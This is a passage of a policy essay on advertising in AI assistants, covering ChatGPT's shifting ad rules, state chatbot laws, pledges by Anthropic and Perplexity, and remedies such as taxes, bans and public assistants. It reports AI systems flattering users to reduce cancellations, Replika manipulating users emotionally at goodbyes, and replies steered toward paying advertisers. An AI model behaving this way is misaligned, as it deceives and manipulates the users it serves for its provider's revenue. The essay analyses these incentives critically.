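Legislators have shown more interest in specific rules than in a duty of loyalty. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, find that these laws focus on telling people they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to crises, and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the others take effect in 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's tracker has columns for advertising restrictions and for limits on maximising engagement, but none for loyalty. Public Citizen's tracker, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, does describe one bill, North Carolina's SB 624 (introduced in 2025), as a "Duty of Loyalty".

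Some other bills would affect the loan example more directly. New Jersey's A5607 would restrict the use of chat logs for advertising and make providers liable for injuries even if they took all reasonable care, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). The bill was still in committee in mid-November. Its liability rule differs from a duty of loyalty, which a company can breach without injuring anybody.

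The New Jersey bill follows Winters, Williams and Bouffard's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill from three advocacy groups. A similarly named federal draft, the *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), dated 9 July, would stop providers from using a person's chat log to decide whether to show them an ad for a product or service. That would deal with the first two cases in the table without anyone having to decide what was in the user's best interests. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Response Liability Act* (2026), a bill from February, would stop companies from disclaiming liability when a chatbot's misleading information causes a financial loss. That would help users who were misled, but it doesn't address the conflict of interest.

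Marks argues that courts don't need to wait for any of this, because they have long decided from the facts of a relationship whether someone was acting as a fiduciary. But the best-known early case treated the Character.AI app as a potentially defective product instead of relying on a fiduciary duty. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue claims against the company behind the app over her son's death.

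Deception law already covers the third case in the table. The Federal Trade Commission's 2015 policy, which *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* quotes, treats an ad as deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it is independent or impartial. A reply that secretly favours a paying lender fits that description well. The Commission can also act when a company breaks its own public promises, including a promise of answer independence.

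The Commission would find it harder to act against the first two cases, because a clearly labelled ad isn't deceptive, even if the system chose it using what the user had confided about their debts. The Commission can also prohibit unfair practices that aren't deceptive, but it would have to show that they cause substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid. A provider would reply that anyone can scroll past an ad.

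## Would separating assistants from advertising revenue help?

Separating assistants from advertising revenue would reduce steering, because a provider that earns nothing from advertisers has no reason to favour them. A fiduciary duty would forbid favouring advertisers but leave the incentive in place. Separation would help much less with flattery and attachment, because subscription companies also gain when people keep coming back. The milder forms of separation also rely on the provider to keep its own rules, and OpenAI has loosened several of its ad rules since February 2026.

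### The warning from Google's founders

Sergey Brin and Larry Page described the problem two years before Google sold its first ad. In an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998), they wrote that one of their prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. They thought a search engine that took money for phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They proposed keeping a competitive search engine in academia, where outsiders could see how it worked.

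Google began selling ads in 2000 and kept them separate from its ordinary results, but they have since spread. Battelle (2007) complained about their growing number in *For What It's Worth*. In *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*, Southern (November 2026) reported on ads inside Google's AI-written answers.

Google kept ads out of its search ranking, but in early 2019, when search revenue was below target, its advertising side still pressed the search team to increase the number of searches. Ben Gomes, the head of search, worried in an email, later used as evidence in the US government's antitrust case, that the team was getting "too close to the money". Someone who has to search twice sees two pages of ads, so a target for the number of searches can reward worse results even if advertisers have no influence on the ranking.

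### Six options

The options range roughly from those a provider could adopt alone to those that would need a government or public money. A tax, though compulsory, is less effective than a pledge that a company keeps.

| Option | Paid influence on replies | Pressure of ad revenue on training | Ads chosen using memories | Flattery and attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal wall | Removed, if the wall holds | Reduced, if the wall covers staff and targets | Remain | Remain |
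| Ad-free plans | Removed for people on them | Remains, if everyone gets the same model | Removed for people on them | Remain |
| Pledge to carry no ads | Removed while the pledge lasts | Removed while the pledge lasts | Removed while the pledge lasts | Remain |
| Tax on digital ads | Slightly reduced | Slightly reduced | Slightly reduced | Remain |
| Legal ban on ad revenue | Removed | Removed | Removed | Remain |
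| Public or non-profit assistant | Removed, if it takes no ads | Removed, if it takes no ads | Removed, if it takes no ads | Remain, if user ratings train the model |

None of them deals directly with flattery, which was a problem in ChatGPT before it carried any ads.

### Can an internal wall last?

An internal wall keeps the advertising business away from the people and programs that produce the replies. OpenAI already separates the programs. But the principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) don't specify whether the staff who choose between versions of ChatGPT can see how much ad revenue each version brings in. Hiding those figures would reduce the risk of a gradual bias in training.

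Separating advice from the business it could benefit can work fairly well when a regulator requires it. In 2003, American regulators made ten large investment banks separate their stock analysts from the bankers who sold services to the companies those analysts rated. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) found in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* that analysts whose banks did business with a company were afterwards no more likely than others to rate its shares optimistically, though they were still reluctant to rate the shares badly.

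OpenAI's wall is voluntary, and the company has changed its advertising rules repeatedly. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* counts four changes between March and August 2026, and OpenAI's *Ad policies* show another by November:

| 2026 | OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|
| February | No ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics" |
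| April | Medical, legal and financial advice no longer blocked by default |
| July | Clearer list of the health and finance products that approved advertisers may promote |
| August | Ads for legal advice still banned |
| November | Licensed US professionals may advertise legal services, including for immigration and personal injury |

OpenAI originally planned to test ads at the bottom of ChatGPT's answers. It is now also testing them while ChatGPT generates an image, and *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports a test while ChatGPT processes a request.

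OpenAI said at the launch that it would expand advertising as its safeguards matured. It still bars ads from conversations that reveal grief, emotional dependence on ChatGPT or serious financial hardship, among other things. The rule on financial hardship might protect someone who asks whether to borrow more to pay off their credit cards, although approved American advertisers are now allowed to promote personal loans.

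SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking software, found ads on 28.69% of the commercial healthcare prompts it tried in July. Search Engine Journal notes that these weren't necessarily personal health conversations, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rules. But in August the launch announcement still contained the original promise about regulated topics, and anyone who read only the announcement would have misunderstood where ads could appear.

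All of these changes concern where ads appear and who may buy them. OpenAI still promises that ads won't influence answers, that it will label ads, and that it won't optimise for time spent. The rules it changed had limited how much advertising it could sell, and outsiders noticed because OpenAI publishes those rules. They would be much less likely to notice a change in how it compares models.

### The researcher who resigned over ads

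Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had helped shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned on 9 February 2026, the day the company began testing ads. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported the resignation. Hitzig explained her decision in a New York Times essay, which DT Next also carries in full as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*.

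Hitzig doesn't object to ads as such, and expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its principles. Hitzig worried about later ads, because the company was building a business with strong incentives to override those principles. Facebook once promised its users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, but both commitments eroded. Users had also confided in ChatGPT partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive.

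Hitzig suspects that the erosion has already begun, citing reports that OpenAI optimises for daily active users. Optimising for daily users wouldn't break OpenAI's promise about time spent, since someone can open ChatGPT every day for two minutes. Hitzig infers that OpenAI probably did this by making the model more flattering, but the essay gives no internal evidence for it.

The essay proposes three alternatives, which could be combined:

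- Businesses that use AI to do valuable work would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else, much as American telecom companies pay into a fund for rural and low-income households.
- A board of independent experts and users' representatives would have binding authority over which conversations can inform ads, which policy changes are material, and what the company tells users.
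- A trust or cooperative with a legal duty to its members would control their data. In MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, members already decide case by case whether researchers may use their health records.

The surcharge is the only one of these that could replace advertising. The board could have ruled on the change OpenAI made in April, but Hitzig doesn't give it authority over training, where a bias would be hardest to see. A data trust could keep memories away from the ad system while letting the assistant use them. It would need standing rules, because nobody could approve millions of ads one by one.

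### Who can avoid ads, and at what price?

ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers see no ads. People on the Free plan can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation and deep research. People on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States, can't turn ads off unless they upgrade or return to the Free plan and turn them off there.

OpenAI says that going ad-free doesn't change how ChatGPT answers, so people who pay to avoid ads would still be exposed to any bias that ad revenue had introduced in training.

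Poorer people may also see more of the ads. *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, an August 2026 audit by Lurie and colleagues, used 91 simulated accounts to represent users from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-ups. The audit used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. That is about one ad for every 35 conversations.

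The odds of receiving an ad were 2% lower for each additional $1,000 of median household income in an account's neighbourhood. If this pattern holds across the whole range, an account from a neighbourhood where median household income is $50,000 higher has about 0.36 times the odds (0.98⁵⁰). The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but their sample was too small to settle the question.

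The audit can't show why this happened. Advertisers may have chosen certain areas, or the system may have valued some audiences differently. Either could happen without OpenAI deliberately targeting poorer people. Research on other platforms shows no consistent pattern. In *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), TikTok accounts on cheaper phones received more ads, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. *Beyond content analysis* (2019) found that people were more likely to receive targeted web ads as their income rose to €90,000, and less likely above that.

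If the result holds for real users, the people who see the most ads are also the least able to pay to remove them, which is an argument against relying on paid plans. But removing ads without replacing the revenue could leave these people with a worse assistant or none, so a fair remedy also has to include funding for free access.

### Companies that promise no ads

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has taken the opposite position to OpenAI. Its *Claude is a space to think* promises that users won't see sponsored links beside their conversations, and that advertisers won't influence Claude's replies or place products in them. In the company's example, a user mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look for the most likely cause, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell.

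Anthropic objects even to ads that are separate from the assistant's replies, because they give a company an incentive to keep people in the conversation. It also argues that advertising tends to expand once a company builds it into its revenue targets, which fits Google's history. Anthropic earns its revenue from business contracts and subscriptions, and acknowledges that this model has trade-offs.

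The pledge isn't binding, since the company says only that it will be transparent about its reasons if it needs to "revisit this approach". The company also wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings for users, but doesn't say whether it would take a commission, which could bias Claude's advice much as an ad could. Its claim that Claude's "only incentive" is to give a helpful answer is too strong, because a company that sells subscriptions has an incentive to keep its subscribers.

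Perplexity, an AI search company, has changed its position on advertising twice. According to Contrary Research's *Can anything break the ad-driven internet?*, the company used to state on its website that search should be free from the influence of advertising, but removed the line shortly before announcing ads in 2024. According to TechRound, it argued that subscriptions alone couldn't support its plan to share revenue with publishers. By October 2025 it had stopped accepting new advertisers, and in February 2026 its executives told the Financial Times that they had no plans for more ads.

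One of them explained that a user "needs to believe this is the best possible answer", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Perplexity Pulling Sponsored Answers From AI Platform*. An Ipsos survey cited by eMarketer gives this concern some support, since 63% of American adults said that ads in AI search results made them trust the results less. But eMarketer also reports that Perplexity was struggling to make money from ads. A company can give up a failing business much more easily than one that brings in most of its revenue, so Perplexity's exit is weak evidence that concern for trust would restrain a successful ad seller.

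Other companies have abandoned similar positions. Netflix refused to carry ads for years, then launched a plan with ads in November 2022 after losing subscribers earlier that year. In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called ads a "last resort" (Tangermann, *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*). Neeva, a search engine founded by a former head of Google's advertising business, kept its promise not to carry ads but closed to the public in 2023.

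### Do subscription services care less about engagement?

A company that charges a flat fee earns nothing extra when a conversation gets longer, and each additional reply uses computing power. It therefore has less reason than an ad-funded company to prolong a visit, but it has a strong reason to prevent cancellations.

Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and 5% of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber stays for 1/0.05 = 20 months and pays $400. If a more flattering version of the assistant reduces cancellations to 4%, the average subscriber stays for 25 months and pays $500, so the company earns $100 more per subscriber even if nobody uses the app more. The trials of relationship-seeking chatbots suggest that a low cancellation rate could reflect attachment as well as satisfaction.

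A subscription company may pursue viewing time too. In *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015), Netflix executives Gomez-Uribe and Hunt explained that the company wanted its recommendations to keep people subscribed. It judged experiments by viewing time as well as cancellations, because viewing time was closely related to whether people stayed. Netflix was still years away from selling ads, but it already played the next episode automatically. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (2025), Schaffner, Ulloa and colleagues found that participants watched less when they turned this feature off.

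Companion apps are a closer comparison. Replika makes most of its money from subscriptions, yet in the audit by De Freitas it responded to 31% of goodbyes with emotional manipulation. Flourish, the wellbeing app in the same audit, never did. This suggests that a company's goals for its product can matter more than whether it sells ads, though a comparison of two apps can't establish that.

Meta has sold ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram in Europe since November 2023, initially for €9.99 a month on the web. Subscribers pay to remove the ads and to stop Meta from using their data for ad targeting. Meta didn't promise to rank their posts differently, so they presumably see much the same engagement-based feed as everyone else. A company has little reason to build a separate feed for a small group of subscribers, or a separate model for people who pay for an assistant.

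Subscriptions therefore remove the incentive to sell users other companies' products and weaken the incentive to prolong visits, but companies still have an incentive to make leaving difficult. The evidence is indirect, because these services differ in many ways besides how they make money. A better test would offer the same assistant to randomly chosen groups under each business model, let the company optimise each version for revenue, and compare users' wellbeing a year later.

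### What giving up ads would cost

OpenAI could currently replace its advertising income fairly easily. eMarketer's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* puts its annualised advertising revenue at $100 million in March 2026 and $1 billion on 31 August. OpenAI's total revenue in 2025 was $20 billion, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. By the end of November 2026, its annualised total revenue was about $50 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal.

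At the August pace, ad revenue would be about 2% of the November total. The actual share is probably higher, because the advertising business has grown since then. To replace $1 billion, OpenAI would have to raise its other revenue by roughly 2%, so a surcharge on business customers like the one Hitzig proposes could be small. The surcharge wouldn't cover the whole cost of free access, but ads don't cover it now either.

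OpenAI aims to earn $100 billion from ads in 2030, twice its current total revenue. If it gets anywhere near that figure, its investors, staff and free users will all depend on advertising, and it will be much harder than it is now for OpenAI to give up ads voluntarily or for lawmakers to ban them.

### Taxes, bans and break-ups

A tax would make advertising less profitable without prohibiting it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson proposed a 50% tax on digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (2024). If OpenAI earned $1 billion from ads in a year, it would owe $250 million. Maryland has taxed digital advertising revenue at 2.5% to 10% since 2022, and companies have fought the tax in court.

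The effect of a tax on ad revenue depends on what else the company values, such as keeping subscribers. In the earlier dishwasher example, a reply that suggests buying a new machine earns 9 cents more from ads than one that only explains how to clean the filter. A 50% tax cuts that difference to 4.5 cents. If the company expects to lose 6 cents in subscriptions by suggesting a new machine, the tax makes the cleaning advice more profitable. If it expects to lose only 2 cents, suggesting a new machine remains more profitable. A tax therefore works best when users can notice bad advice and leave, although they also need the tax least in that case.

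A break-up would force a provider to sell its advertising business. The new owner would still have to pay the provider for space beside the replies, and if that payment depended on clicks, the provider would have the same incentive as before. A fixed annual fee would weaken that incentive, but the two companies would probably base next year's fee on this year's clicks.

A ban on earning money from ads would avoid this problem. It would also have to cover commissions, or providers could replace ads with a share of each sale. In the United States, it would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects advertising to some extent. A narrower ban, such as the federal draft that would stop chat logs from being used to select ads, would protect what assistants remember about people but leave the provider dependent on advertisers.

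Even a law separating assistants from advertising may not last. Congress separated ordinary banking from most of the securities business in 1933, then repealed much of that separation in 1999. But those 66 years are much longer than Perplexity's position on ads lasted, and a company can't repeal a law on its own.

### Assistants run for the public

A public assistant comes closest to the remedy Brin and Page proposed. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose training data and methods are open to anyone. Researchers could at least look in it for the subtle commercial bias that they can't rule out in a closed model. But the model is only part of an assistant, and somebody would still have to pay to run one with memory for millions of people.

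Public funding creates a different conflict of interest, since a government might want an assistant to describe its policies favorably. A public assistant could also flatter its users if its managers had to justify their budget with high ratings or frequent use. Non-profit control doesn't guarantee an ad-free assistant either. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation still controls the company that sells ads in ChatGPT. A public or non-profit assistant would need a binding rule against advertising, and funding that doesn't depend on how many people open it each day.
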